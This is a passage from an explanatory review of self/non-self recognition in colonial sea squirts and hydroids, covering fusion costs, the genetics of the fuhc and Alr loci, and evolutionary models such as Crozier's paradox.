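Buss proposed that recognition evolved to keep out such parasites, on the assumption that fusion is harmful. Chadwick-Furman and Weissman measured the harm in the Monterey marina in 1990 and 1991. They attached newly settled colonies to glass plates, placing each one alone, next to an incompatible colony, or next to a compatible one that then fused with it. They used 274 colonies, in four groups that had settled in different seasons. Every four to seven days they counted zooids, buds and eggs.

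Colonies that grew alone did best by most measures. In the groups that settled in January and May, they grew faster than both rejecting and fused colonies. In all four groups, each partner in a fused pair produced less than half as many eggs as a colony growing alone. No fused colony in the October group reached maturity. One pair from that group fused in January, grew to a combined 366 zooids, and died in March without producing an egg.

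Two fused partners that each produce less than half as many eggs as a solitary colony together produce fewer eggs than one solitary colony. Chadwick-Furman and Weissman did not have the genetic markers to tell which partner's eggs the zooids contained, but even a parasitic partner that took over every egg in the chimera would have produced more eggs by growing alone. The study did not measure sperm, so a parasitic partner may still gain through sperm production.

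Part of the loss may come from having a neighbour. Chadwick-Furman and Weissman acknowledge that they lacked the proper control, which would have been two pieces of the same colony growing side by side. No colony filled its plate, so space cannot have run out, but two colonies may still have competed for food. In the October group, nine colonies that touched a different species of sea squirt averaged 1,383 eggs, fewer than solitary colonies but more than those touching their own species. These nine could not fuse with their neighbours, so some of the loss has nothing to do with mixed cells.

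Rejecting pairs are a fairer comparison than single colonies because they also had a neighbour. They grew faster than fused pairs in two of the groups. This difference is smaller, but it is the one that matters for the evolution of recognition, because a colony that has already made contact can fuse or reject but cannot go back to being alone. Fusion was therefore the worse option in some seasons, but the results do not show how large the disadvantage is on average.

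Relatedness changes what a colony can afford to lose. Suppose that one partner takes all the reproduction in a chimera, and let *T* be the chimera's expected number of offspring divided by that of a single separate colony, counting the chance of dying young. Apart, each colony has one unit of offspring of its own and gains *r* units through its relative's. Fusion then benefits a certain winner if *T* > 1 + *r*, and a certain loser if *rT* > 1 + *r*. A colony with an even chance of winning needs *T* > 2 whatever the value of *r*:

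| Colony's prospects in the contest | Minimum *T*, unrelated partners | Minimum *T*, full siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to win | 1 | 1.5 |
| Even chance | 2 | 2 |
| Certain to lose | fusion never pays | 3 |

In Monterey the chimeras produced fewer eggs than one solitary colony, and fusion made little difference to survival in most of the groups. If sperm output fell in the same way, *T* was below 1, and fusion would not have benefited even a colony that was certain to win. In some groups, rejecting colonies also produced fewer eggs than solitary ones, so *T* would be higher if measured against rejecting colonies. If winning brings little benefit, selection for it will be weak, which may help explain why loser genotypes persist in natural populations even though winning seems to be heritable.

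The Monterey colonies provide little support for any of the supposed benefits of fusion, which include a larger body, earlier reproduction, and better survival when a predator eats part of the colony. Some solitary colonies in the October group lost nearly all their zooids to predators and still recovered to become the largest in the group. Fused colonies did not start reproducing earlier than solitary ones.

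Voskoboynik, Askren and colleagues, in *Survival Benefits Outweigh Germline Competition Costs in Kin Chimeras*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reach the opposite conclusion for related partners. Both conclusions could be right if conditions differ, since a survival benefit would appear mainly where many colonies die young. By the calculation above, the benefit would have to be large. If each partner is equally likely to produce all of the chimera's offspring, and fusion does not change the number of offspring per surviving colony, a chimera must survive more than twice as often as a separate colony for fusion to be advantageous.

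Stress tolerance is the most plausible of the proposed benefits, because two genomes might suit different conditions. Ballarin and colleagues report that a chimera can switch from one partner's genotype to the other's as the water temperature changes. This would be useful if the favoured genotype copes better with the new temperature, but the switch alone does not show that it does, because temperature may just change which stem cells divide faster.

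### Chimeras in an invasive species

*Didemnum vexillum*, another colonial sea squirt, has invaded temperate coasts around the world and smothers farmed shellfish. Invading populations often descend from a few founders and have little genetic diversity. Some biologists therefore suspect that fusion helps these populations by combining different genotypes in one colony.

In *High fusibility and chimera prevalence in an invasive colonial ascidian*, Casso, Tagliapietra and colleagues (2019) looked for chimeras among nine colonies growing on farmed oysters in Spain's Ebro Delta. They took five zooids from each colony, at least five centimetres apart, and compared them at about 2,000 sites in the genome. Zooids of the same genet matched at about 97% of the sites, and zooids of different genets at 48%. Four of the nine colonies were chimeras, three with two genets and one with three.

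Four of nine colonies is 44%, but with so few colonies the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The method can also miss unequal mixtures. If a tenth of a colony's zooids came from a second genet and were scattered at random, a sample of five zooids would include none of them 59% of the time.

In Venice, the team also paired cut pieces from 15 other colonies, fixing them side by side on glass slides for 30 days. In 20 of the 45 pairs, at least one piece died before the two made contact. All eight surviving pairs from the same colony fused, compared with five of the 16 pairs from different colonies. Only one of those five fused quickly and completely. The other four fused at some points of contact but formed a border or drew back elsewhere. Fused pairs were not significantly more similar across the genome than pairs that stayed apart, though a comparison of five pairs with 11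 could easily miss a moderate difference.

Casso and colleagues think that chimerism may help this *Didemnum* species spread. The survey is weak support for that, because it did not compare the growth or survival of chimeras and other colonies. Crowded oysters and lax recognition could produce just as many chimeras even if chimerism had no benefit. Chimerism may also do less harm in *Didemnum* than in *Botryllus*, because *Didemnum* colonies have no shared blood vessels, so stem cells have much less opportunity to move between partners. A high rate of fusion in this species is therefore a poor guide to how often one *Botryllus* colony takes over another's germline.

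### How often colonies fuse in the sea

The importance of germ-cell parasitism in nature depends on how often compatible colonies meet. Chadwick-Furman and Weissman examined 309 wild *Botryllus* colonies in Monterey and found that 21.4% were touching another colony of their species. They counted only once, in a season when few animals grow on the docks, so the share of colonies that ever touch another must be higher. Contact is not a measure of chimerism, though, because touching colonies may reject each other.

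*High fusion rates among sibling Botryllus schlosseri recruits* collects several other estimates and describes natural rates as still poorly known. The available figures measure different things:

| What researchers counted | Species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wild colonies touching another of their species, Monterey | *Botryllus schlosseri* | 21.4% of 309 |
| Chimeras, estimates from field surveys | *Botryllus schlosseri* | 10–20% |
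| Sibling pairs that fused in the laboratory | *Botryllus schlosseri* | about 50% |
| Young colonies that fused in one field population | *Botrylloides violaceus* | 73% |
| Wild colonies with more than one genet, Ebro Delta | *Didemnum vexillum* | 4 of 9 |

Laboratory pairings cannot show how often colonies fuse in the sea, because the researcher decides which colonies meet. *Botryllus* larvae swim only a short distance, and those that share an allele at the fusion locus tend to settle near one another. Pairing unrelated colonies at random would therefore underestimate how often natural neighbours fuse. Pairing siblings would overestimate it, because some natural neighbours are unrelated and some siblings never meet.

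The same caution applies to Fentress and De Tomaso's finding of complete takeover in 15% of pairs. They used large, healthy colonies descended from Santa Barbara animals and had already selected pairs that fuse. The 15% is the chance of complete takeover of the testes after fusion, for those colonies in laboratory tanks. It does not contradict the finding that most of the Monterey chimeras showed some takeover, because that finding included partial cases and takeover of body tissue.

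Laboratory conditions can also change the result of a fusion. Earlier laboratory studies had described the resorption of one partner as inevitable, but Chadwick-Furman and Weissman saw none in the marina, where the zooids of both partners lived side by side until the whole colony died. Genetic differences between the colonies cannot explain this contrast, because in an earlier experiment identical copies of the same chimeras were less stable in the laboratory than in the marina.

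## Mapping the genes that decide between fusion and rejection

In *Botryllus*, one locus determines both whether two colonies fuse and whether one colony's stem cells can invade the other. Taketa and De Tomaso recount that early observers of a related genus thought fusion depended on "some similarity" between colonies and on their age, size and colour. In 1957 Oka and Watanabe inferred that a single genetic factor controls fusion in one *Botryllus* species, and later crosses confirmed this in *Botryllus schlosseri*.

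Crosses can show whether a single locus controls fusion because one locus predicts particular proportions. If an AB colony mates with a CD colony, a quarter of the offspring are AC, a quarter AD, a quarter BC and a quarter BD. Each shares an allele with both parents and should fuse with either. Among siblings, only AC with BD and AD with BC share no allele, so three quarters of sibling pairs should fuse. If colonies had to match at two loci on different chromosomes, the figure would be nine sixteenths. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena (2025), in *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, report that more than 100 crosses by independent groups all fit a single locus. The laboratory estimate that about half of sibling pairs fuse is below the predicted three quarters. Some of those pairs may have been half-siblings, of which only half should fuse, or may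 not have reacted.

### From a cross to a stretch of DNA

To locate a gene that controls fusion, researchers breed colonies of known fusion type and look for DNA markers that offspring inherit together with the type. Paired chromosomes exchange segments when eggs and sperm form, so the closer a marker is to the gene, the less often the two are separated. Using partly inbred lines, De Tomaso's team narrowed the *Botryllus* locus, called *fuhc* (for fusion/histocompatibility), to a region whose two ends are separated in about 1.3% of eggs or sperm, which corresponds to about 1.3 million DNA letters in this part of the genome.

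The team could not join the sequenced pieces of this region into one stretch. De Thier, Lebel and colleagues (2025) did so in *First chromosome-level genome assembly of the colonial chordate model Botryllus schlosseri (Tunicata)*, and also separated the two copies of each chromosome. The locus covers about 800,000 of the genome's 533 million base pairs.

A region of this size contains many genes. The team used software to predict them, picked those that resembled known recognition or immune proteins, and sequenced these in two colonies that rejected each other. A gene that is identical in both colonies cannot explain the rejection. For the remaining genes, the team checked whether wild colonies fused when they shared a variant and rejected each other when they did not.

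### The dispute over the marker

One gene passed this test in 2005. In Stanford Medicine's *Stanford study of sea squirt provides clue to human immune system* (2005), De Tomaso said it "by itself predicts whether two colonies will fuse or reject". Rinkevich, Douek and colleagues questioned the claim in *The candidate Fu/HC gene in Botryllus schlosseri (Urochordata) and ascidians' historecognition*. *The Candidate Histocompatibility Locus of a Basal Chordate Encodes Two Highly Polymorphic Proteins* reports that the gene is in fact two genes, 227 DNA letters apart. They are now called *fuhc-sec* and *fuhc-tm*. Two more candidates, *HSP40L* and *BHF* (*Botryllus* histocompatibility factor), lie close by. Any of the four might encode the ligand, the molecule on one colony that the other colony's receptors bind.

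| Protein | Where it goes in mammalian cells | Differences between variants |
|---|---|---|
| fuhc-sec | out of the cell | about 25 of 550 amino acids |
| fuhc-tm | cell surface | 10–15 of 535 amino acids |
| HSP40L | cell interior | mostly at the end that binds other proteins |
| BHF | inner side of the cell membrane | few |

Breeding alone can hardly separate these four genes because they all lie within about 110,000 base pairs. At this region's recombination rate, *BHF* and *fuhc-sec* would separate in only about one egg or sperm in 1,500, *fuhc-tm* and *HSP40L* in one in 12,500, and *fuhc-sec* and *fuhc-tm* in about one in 440,000. So if one of the four is the ligand, the others will also correlate with fusion in almost every family. Wild colonies are more informative because their ancestors' chromosomes have been recombining for many generations.

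The case for *BHF* comes from wild-type variation of this kind. Voskoboynik and colleagues searched for every variable gene active in colonies of known fusion type, without favouring genes that looked immune-related. *BHF* predicted fusion and rejection, while neighbouring genes predicted them poorly. *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model for the Study* therefore treats *BHF* as the histocompatibility gene. *Search for MHC/TCR-Like Systems in Living Organisms* mentions scepticism about the analysis, which gave three neighbouring genes different predictive power even though colonies nearly always inherit them together.

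Stronger objections to *BHF* as the ligand are that it varies too little to label hundreds of types, and that a protein on the inner side of the membrane cannot touch another colony. *BHF* does seem necessary for the reaction, because when researchers used short RNA molecules to reduce its activity, touching colonies neither fused nor rejected each other. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena think it helps assemble the receptors.

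They favour *fuhc-sec* as the ligand because it varies most and shows the clearest signs of natural selection for diversity. They also cite how the severity of rejection varies. Scars can appear within 12 hours or take more than 60, and the same pair of genotypes reacts the same way each time. In one pair with a minimal reaction, the most similar *fuhc-sec* variants differed by only six amino acids, about 1% of the protein, while the other candidate genes differed as much as usual. A partial match at the ligand would explain the mild reaction.

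A single pair is weak evidence, though De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena report that they have since identified more genotypes with a range of reactions. The fuhc-sec protein also has no anchor to the cell surface. It can attach to fuhc-tm when researchers make cells produce both, but in the blood of *Botryllus* different cells produce them. Replacing only *fuhc-sec* in a living colony and checking whether its fusion type changes would be a more direct test.

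### Missing-self recognition

Whatever the ligand is, the fusion rule limits how recognition can work. An AB colony fuses with an AC colony even though C is foreign to it, so the trigger for rejection is the absence of a familiar allele. Immunologists call this missing-self recognition. Natural killer cells, white blood cells that attack cells lacking the body's normal markers, also use it. A *Botryllus* colony can recognise each of its two alleles separately, so an AB colony can fuse with an AC colony on one side and a BD colony on the other.

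Experiments on two receptor genes in the *fuhc* locus suggest how a shared allele prevents rejection. *fester, A candidate allorecognition receptor from a primitive chordate* (2006) introduced the first gene, *fester*, which has about 100 known variants in the United States. A colony's variants do not exactly predict which colonies it will fuse with, so *fester* is unlikely to be the ligand. Researchers took pairs of incompatible colonies that shared one variant of the receptor and injected them with an antibody that binds that variant. Some pairs then fused, apparently because the antibody had activated the receptor as a shared allele normally would. This happened only when at least one colony in the pair had two copies of the variant.

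The second receptor gene, *uncle fester*, hardly varies. In *Allorecognition in a basal chordate consists of independent activating and inhibitory pathways* (2011), McKitrick, Muscat and colleagues showed that the two receptors have separate roles. Reducing the activity of *uncle fester* stopped incompatible colonies from rejecting each other but did not make them fuse, and compatible colonies still fused normally. An antibody against this receptor had the opposite effect to the *fester* antibody, turning a fusion in progress into a rejection. When researchers attached the *uncle fester* antibody to magnetic beads and applied it to one ampulla, only that ampulla reacted.

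Reducing the activity of *fester* stopped both compatible and incompatible colonies from reacting to each other. The simplest explanation, that contact starts a rejection through *uncle fester* and a shared allele stops it through *fester*, predicts instead that compatible colonies would reject each other. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena now suggest that a colony needs a constant weak signal from its own markers to stay reactive. Natural killer cells similarly become unresponsive if they develop in an animal without the usual marker.

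Rodriguez-Valbuena, Salcedo and colleagues (2025) place the two receptors in a family of more than 35 *fester* genes and describe a second family, the *fester* co-receptors. A colony uses about ten of the *fester* genes on average, each apparently paired with a particular co-receptor. The co-receptors have short signalling sequences on the inner end of the protein, which *fester* and *uncle fester* lack, that can activate or inhibit a response. Two co-receptor genes can switch between an activating and an inhibitory form. *Uncle fester* is absent from some colonies, so it cannot be the only receptor that starts rejection.

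### Recognition in *Hydractinia*

*Hydractinia symbiolongicarpus* is a hydroid, a relative of corals, that grows as a mat of polyps on snail shells inhabited by hermit crabs. Colonies often meet because several larvae can settle on one shell. Huene, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *A family of unusual immunoglobulin superfamily genes in an invertebrate histocompatibility complex*, describe two recognition genes in this species, *Alr1* and *Alr2*. In laboratory strains, the outcome depends on whether the colonies share at least one allele at each gene:

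| Shared allele at *Alr1* | Shared allele at *Alr2* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | lasting fusion |
| Yes | No | fusion, then separation |
| No | Yes | fusion, then separation |
| No | No | rejection |

Rejecting colonies fire harpoon-like stinging structures into each other, and one may grow over the other. As in *Botryllus*, a shared allele prevents the attack.

Both genes encode proteins that span the cell membrane and have highly variable outer parts. In laboratory tests, each protein binds to copies of itself on neighbouring cells, but only if their outer parts have similar sequences. The same protein could therefore serve as both marker and receptor. *The Hydractinia cell atlas reveals cellular and molecular principles of cnidarian coloniality* (Salamanca-Díaz, Horkan and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Alr1* is active in cells of the outer skin, and shows experimentally that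 this layer, but not the inner one, distinguishes self from non-self. This fits the binding model, because the outer skin is the tissue that touches a neighbouring colony.

*Alr1* and *Alr2* do not always predict how colonies collected in the wild will respond to each other, so at least one more recognition gene probably exists. Inbred laboratory strains could hide such a gene because their members are alike across most of the genome. Powell, Moreno and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic Background and Allorecognition Phenotype in Hydractinia symbiolongicarpus*, crossed inbred lines with wild animals to look for one. In three genetic backgrounds, they found no modifying gene outside the region that contains *Alr1* and *Alr2*. The crosses could reveal only genes that have an effect in a single copy, so a recessive gene could still exist elsewhere in the genome.

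The region contains many candidate genes. Huene and colleagues sequenced 11.8 million letters of DNA and found a family of 41 *Alr* sequences, almost all of them in the region. They classed 18 as working genes and 12 as broken ones, and were unsure about the other 11. On average, two proteins from the family match at only about 24% of their amino acids, so the family has probably been diverging for a long time.

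### How biologists count the variants

Biologists first inferred the number of *fuhc* alleles from how rarely random pairs of colonies fuse. Two colonies with two alleles each have four chances of a match. If a population has *n* equally common alleles, the probability that two unrelated colonies share one is about

4/*n*

With 100 alleles, one pair in 25 should fuse, and with 300 alleles, one in 75. Small samples give poor estimates of allele numbers this high, because with 300 alleles, a test of 100 random pairs would produce no fusions about a quarter of the time.

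The formula usually underestimates the number of alleles. Common alleles cause most of the matches, so a population can contain many rare alleles that hardly affect the fusion rate. Relatives in the sample lower the estimate further because they fuse more often than strangers. Sequencing can reveal rare variants, but it overestimates the number if some differences in DNA do not affect recognition.

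Published estimates differ accordingly. *The Candidate Histocompatibility Locus of a Basal Chordate Encodes Two Highly Polymorphic Proteins* gives between 50 and hundreds of recognition types in most populations. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena give more than 300 alleles and, like Rodriguez-Valbuena and colleagues, put the worldwide total above 1,000. That total may cover more than one species, because *Botryllus schlosseri* consists of five genetically distinct groups that De Thier and colleagues describe as cryptic species, meaning species that look alike.

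*Hydractinia* has tens to hundreds of alleles at each of its two genes. Requiring a match at both makes accidental fusion much rarer than requiring a match at one. With 50 equally common alleles at each gene, and no tendency for particular alleles to occur together, only about 0.6% of unrelated pairs would match at both. A single gene would need about 600 alleles to make matches that rare.

### How inherited receptors tell hundreds of variants apart

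The human immune system can make fine distinctions because its T cells cut and rejoin receptor genes at random. The body then tests the resulting cells and keeps the useful ones. Invertebrates lack the genes for this cutting and rejoining, so a colony relies on the receptor genes it inherited.

One solution would be a separate receptor for each marker. Some flowering plants use such pairs to reject their own pollen, but their populations usually have only 10 to 30 types. A new type requires matching changes in two genes, and a plant with only one of the changes would have a receptor that does not fit its marker.

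If a protein binds itself, as in *Hydractinia*, a new type needs a change in only one gene. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena doubt that even this could produce hundreds of types, because each new variant would have to bind itself but no other variant. The *Hydractinia* experiments make self-binding more plausible than this objection suggests, at least in that species. But they do not show how many types self-binding can distinguish, since variants with similar sequences may bind one another and count as one type.

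De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena propose that in *Botryllus*, several receptor pairs each bind a different patch of fuhc-sec, and the cell adds up their activating and inhibitory signals. Combinations of patch forms could then provide the variety. Ten patches with two forms each would give 1,024 variants, although no receptor would have to distinguish more than two forms. A full match would produce a strong inhibitory signal and lead to fusion. A partial match would lead to rejection, and no match would produce no reaction, as can happen when different species touch.

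The colony would still need some way to recognize which combination is its own. In the proposed process, which De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena call education, cells adjust their receptors to the colony's own markers during development. They point out that when researchers remove the ampullae, new ones grow back with the same fusion type and the same pattern of receptor activity. But the pattern would also return if the colony simply inherited it.

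In mammals, natural killer cells that have become unresponsive in an animal without the usual marker start to work again after transfer to a normal animal, so their surroundings must help to set their sensitivity. A similar transfer between *Botryllus* colonies with different alleles could be a better test of whether their cells also adjust. Even the binding of the *fester* receptors to fuhc-sec is still a hypothesis.

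### Separate origins and shared parts

Sponges also recognise their own tissue, and their candidate genes form a family too. Fusion appears to be inherited in a more complex way than in *Botryllus*. According to De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena, the candidate proteins in sponges, hydroids and sea squirts are unrelated to one another and to the immune proteins of mammals. This suggests that highly specific recognition evolved independently in each group.

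Some components of these systems may still be old. The *fester* and *Alr* proteins both contain immunoglobulin domains, which are also found in antibodies. Huene and colleagues identified these domains in *Alr* proteins mainly from computer predictions of the proteins' shape, because their sequences have changed so much. Many *Alr* proteins also carry the activating or inhibitory sequences found in mammalian immune receptors, and the *Hydractinia* genome encodes relatives of the enzymes that respond to them. If these sequences work the same way in hydroids, separate recognition systems may have come to use the same ancient signalling pathway. Nobody has yet shown that *Hydractinia* uses that pathway to accept or reject a neighbour.

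In vertebrates, a cluster of genes called the major histocompatibility complex (MHC) strongly affects whether a body accepts a transplant. McKitrick and De Tomaso (2009), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Allorecognition in a Basal Chordate*, called the MHC's relationship to older recognition systems unclear. *How Single-Cell Transcriptomics of Hydractinia Is Informing the Evolution of Cnidarian Sensory Systems* still leaves open whether the *Hydractinia* system shares an origin even with those of other marine invertebrates.

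A preprint by Rivera, Petty and Baxevanis (2026), *An Ancient, Structurally Conserved Allorecognition Gene Complex Predates the Divergence of Major Cnidarian Lineages*, describes a long cluster of candidate recognition genes in another hydroid, *Podocoryna americana*, arranged similarly to those in *Hydractinia*. It also suggests that the hydroid complex and the MHC may have a common origin, because both contain rows of duplicated genes whose proteins have similar predicted shapes.

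The evidence for a shared hydroid complex is stronger than the evidence for a link to the MHC. But *The genome of the colonial hydroid Hydractinia* (Schnitzler, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes another *Podocoryna* species as closely related to *Hydractinia*, so a match between the two genera does not by itself show that the complex is older than the major groups of corals, jellyfish and hydroids. Rows of duplicated genes are also poor evidence of common descent. Mice and humans, for example, evolved natural killer cell receptors that do the same job but belong to unrelated families, each a cluster of duplicated genes. Rivera and colleagues are still comparing genomes from other animal groups to test the proposed link to the MHC.

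## Models of why recognition genes have hundreds of variants

The more alleles a population has at its fusion locus, the better fusion separates relatives from strangers. Suppose that a *Botryllus* population has 300 equally common alleles and that every colony carries two different ones. Two unrelated colonies then share an allele with probability

1 − (298 × 297)/(300 × 299) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. The 75% chance for full siblings whose parents carry four different alleles is 56 times as high.

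How many fusions join relatives also depends on who the neighbours are. If one neighbour in ten is a full sibling and the others are strangers, the results are:

| Alleles in the population | Strangers that can fuse | Share of fusions that join siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 18% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 68% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 95% |

The first hundred alleles provide most of the protection against fusion with strangers. Increasing the number from 300 to 1,000 prevents fewer than one additional fusion per hundred contacts. A good explanation therefore has to cover both how the diversity arose and why it kept growing when each new allele added so little.

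### Crozier's paradox

In 1986 Crozier pointed out that recognition should eliminate the genetic variation it depends on. Suppose that each colony carries one allele instead of two, touches one random neighbour, and has 10% more offspring if it fuses with a match. Allele A makes up 60% of the population and allele B 40%. Carriers of A find a match 60% of the time and average 1.06 times the offspring of an unfused colony, while carriers of B average 1.04 times. In the next generation A makes up 60.5%, and after about 70 generations it passes 99%. By then almost any two colonies can fuse, so colonies can no longer use the gene to tell relatives from strangers.

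New alleles do even worse. In a population with only one type, a colony with a new allele matches no other colony and has 9% fewer offspring than the rest.

Common alleles have a much smaller advantage once there are many alleles. Among 300 alleles, one that is twice as common as the others gains only about 0.03% per generation and needs roughly 2,000 generations to take over. That is still a short time in evolutionary terms, but the slower takeover means the paradox is most severe at the start, when a population has few types.

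### If fusion is harmful

The paradox depends on fusion being beneficial. Suppose fusion reduces a colony's offspring by 10%. Relative to a colony that doesn't fuse, carriers of A then average 0.94 as many offspring and carriers of B 0.96, so B spreads until the two alleles are equally common. Any new allele then has an advantage, because its carriers rarely fuse.

Biologists had suggested that recognition protects a body against parasitic cells of its own species, but they had no direct evidence that such cells exist in nature. Buss (1982), in *Somatic cell parasitism and the evolution of somatic tissue compatibility*, reported one in the slime mould *Dictyostelium mucoroides*. His finding gives a reason to expect harm, but one parasite in one slime mould cannot show how often such cells damage colonies of sea squirts or corals.

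Parasitism alone does not favour rare alleles, because one partner's loss is the other's gain. Suppose that two colonies fuse and one produces all the eggs and sperm, but the chimera has as many offspring as the two colonies would have had apart. Unless a fusion allele tends to occur in winning genotypes, its carriers win as often as they lose, and on average it leaves as many copies as it would have without fusion. Rare alleles gain only if fused pairs have fewer offspring in total than separate pairs. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena credit germ-cell parasitism with creating and maintaining the diversity of the *fuhc* locus, since losing the germline amounts to evolutionary death for the losing colony, but their argument omits the offspring that the winner gains.

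A second difficulty is that if fusion does more harm than good, colonies that never fuse should take over. Czaran, Hoekstra and Aanen (2014), in *Selection against somatic parasitism can maintain allorecognition in fungi*, discuss an earlier proposal by Aanen and others that fusion is useful within one body, for example when the threads of a fungus join into a network, and that fusion between individuals may be a side effect of an imperfect test for self. Feldgarden and Yund (1992), in *Allorecognition in Colonial Marine Invertebrates*, had raised the same question about marine animals, asking whether selection favours fusion with kin or with self.

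Some arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that one contact in five is with a detached piece of the same colony, that fusing with such a piece adds 10% to a colony's offspring, and that fusing with a stranger costs 10%. A colony whose allele has frequency *x* then has relative success

1 + 0.02 − 0.08*x*

while a colony that rejects everything has success 1. Rare alleles do best, because a colony's own pieces match however rare its allele is, so Crozier's paradox disappears. But with a single allele in the population, fusing colonies have a success of only 0.94, and rejecting everything is better. The two strategies are equal at four equally common alleles, and at 300 the fusing colonies get nearly the full 2%. On these numbers, recognition pays only once a population has several alleles, so something else must account for the first few. One possibility is that a body which rejected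 its own tissue would suffer much more than this example assumes.

*Botryllus* colonies can fuse if they share one allele, which is a looser rule than a pure test for self would require. If both alleles had to match, a colony would still accept its own pieces, but it would fuse with only a quarter of its full siblings and about one stranger in 45,000. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena consider the reason for the looser rule an open question. Colonies may benefit from fusing with relatives, or the rule may just follow from missing-self recognition, in which any familiar allele stops the attack.

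### A simulation of cell parasites

Czaran and colleagues tested whether parasitic cells could drive the evolution of many recognition types from a single one. They simulated a fungus-like organism on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, with one individual per site. Neighbours fuse if they have the same recognition allele. A parasitic mutant lowers the output of the fused body but contributes more than its share of the spores.

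In the settings with the stronger parasite, a body made entirely of parasites loses 20% of its output. When the parasite fuses with one ordinary neighbour, the equal mixture loses 10%, and the parasite supplies 80% of the spores. If fusion also brings the benefit that the team assumed in some runs, the pair produces 1.89 times as many spores as one ordinary individual. The parasite contributes 1.51 of this, compared with 0.8 if it had grown alone, and its partner contributes 0.38 instead of 1.

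Each run began with one recognition type and no parasites, and rare mutations produced new types and parasites. A new type starts without parasites and cannot fuse with the infested individuals around it, so it spreads until a parasitic mutant arises among its members. Parasites and non-parasites almost never coexisted for long. In some runs new types appeared and spread fast enough to drive the parasites out, and in others the parasites took over the whole population.

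An earlier model without spatial structure, by Nauta and Hoekstra in 1994, could preserve a limited number of types that were already fairly common, but it could not explain how a new type spreads when it is rare. In the grid model, a new type can expand into areas where parasites have lowered the output of other types.

The result depends heavily on the settings:

- Parasites usually won if they cost the body only 10% of its output, or if the cost applied only when every fused individual was parasitic.
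- Fusion benefits helped the parasites, because new types had few partners and missed out on the benefit.
- Scattering at least 10% of the spores across the whole grid let parasites take over, whereas scattering 1–5% helped new types when the parasite's advantage was moderate.

*Botryllus* probably meets the last condition. Its fusion types cluster in space, as expected if most larvae settle near their parents. Czaran and colleagues caution that field studies may have underestimated dispersal, because the larvae had clean surfaces close to the source colonies and did not need to swim further.

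A more serious problem for *Botryllus* is that the simulated organism reproduces only asexually, so a new recognition type stays free of parasites until another mutation occurs. In a sexual species, a cross can combine a new fusion allele with a parasitic genotype in one generation, and the new type loses that advantage. The model also assumes that parasites do worse alone, and it is unclear whether this holds for the *Botryllus* genotypes that win after fusion.

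The hypothesis is hard to test by looking for parasites. In the simulation, the threat of parasitism is enough to produce many types, which then keep the parasites out. Czaran and colleagues know of only a few parasitic mutants in fungi, which is consistent with their model, but parasites would also be scarce if they had never influenced the number of types.

Rare types might also gain by attacking their neighbours. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* touch, they exchange proteins from their outer membranes, including toxins. *Infectious polymorphic toxins delivered by outer membrane exchange discriminate kin in myxobacteria* (Vassallo, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that each toxin gene comes with a gene for immunity to it. A new pair can therefore spread by killing strains that lack the immunity. Rejection in *Botryllus* has no obvious equivalent, because it damages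 the tissue of both colonies where they meet.

### If rare types can keep looking for a match

Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, question another assumption of earlier models, that an individual that meets a mismatched partner loses that chance to cooperate. Many animals can leave a mismatched partner and try another.

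Suppose that a share *θ* of encounters are with genetically identical relatives and the rest are with strangers. After each mismatch, the individual tries again with probability *α*. If its recognition allele has frequency *x*, it eventually finds a match with probability

(*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*) / (1 − *α*(1 − *θ*)(1 − *x*))

With *θ* at one quarter, this gives:

| Chance of trying again after a mismatch | Rare allele (1% of the population) finds a match | Common allele (40%) finds a match |
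|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 99% |

Repeated encounters thus remove most of the common allele's advantage. The rare allele gains an advantage only if its carriers also have partners that are more likely to help. Nearly all individuals that match a rare allele are relatives, whereas many that match a common allele are unrelated. In the example, average relatedness to a matching partner is 0.97 for the rare allele and 0.45 for the common one. Individuals that accept help without giving any can therefore spread more easily among carriers of common alleles, and rare alleles become associated with helping.

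Grafen had suggested this advantage earlier, but Rousset and Roze calculated that it is usually too weak to outweigh the common allele's advantage. In the 2022 model, searching removes most of the common allele's advantage, so there is much less to outweigh. Recognition remained stable in over half of the conditions that favoured it even when a very rare type with few relatives nearby lost nine times as much fitness in total from searching as from helping.

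The explanation suits birds and mammals that choose whom to help. An attached colony cannot leave its neighbours, and only about a fifth of the *Botryllus* colonies in the Monterey survey were touching another of their species. A colony that rejects one neighbour can still accept another, but it has few chances to do so. The best time to search is before the larva attaches. *Botryllus* larvae that share a fusion allele tend to settle together, which could help rare types find matches. To support the model, researchers would have to show that larvae with rare alleles find matching neighbours nearly as often as larvae with common ones.

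### If infections keep the genes diverse

Crozier himself suggested that recognition depends on genes that some other kind of selection keeps diverse. Resistance to infection became the favourite candidate, because pathogens tend to adapt to the most common type of host. In the two-allele example, suppose that infection reduces carriers' offspring by a fraction equal to one fifth of their allele's frequency. Carriers of A then average 1.06 × 0.88, or 0.93, and carriers of B average 1.04 × 0.92, or 0.96. The rarer allele therefore becomes more common, even though fusion is beneficial.

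This works smoothly only if the pathogens adapt at once. In *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, Scott, Grafen and West (2023) modelled pathogens that adapt to whichever allele was common some generations earlier. Diversity lasted only when the pathogens adapted quickly and did moderate or severe harm. If the delay is long, an allele can become nearly universal before the pathogens adapt to it. If infections are too mild, they cannot offset the benefit of carrying a common allele. If they are very severe, allele frequencies swing so widely that alleles are lost, unless the pathogens adapt almost immediately.

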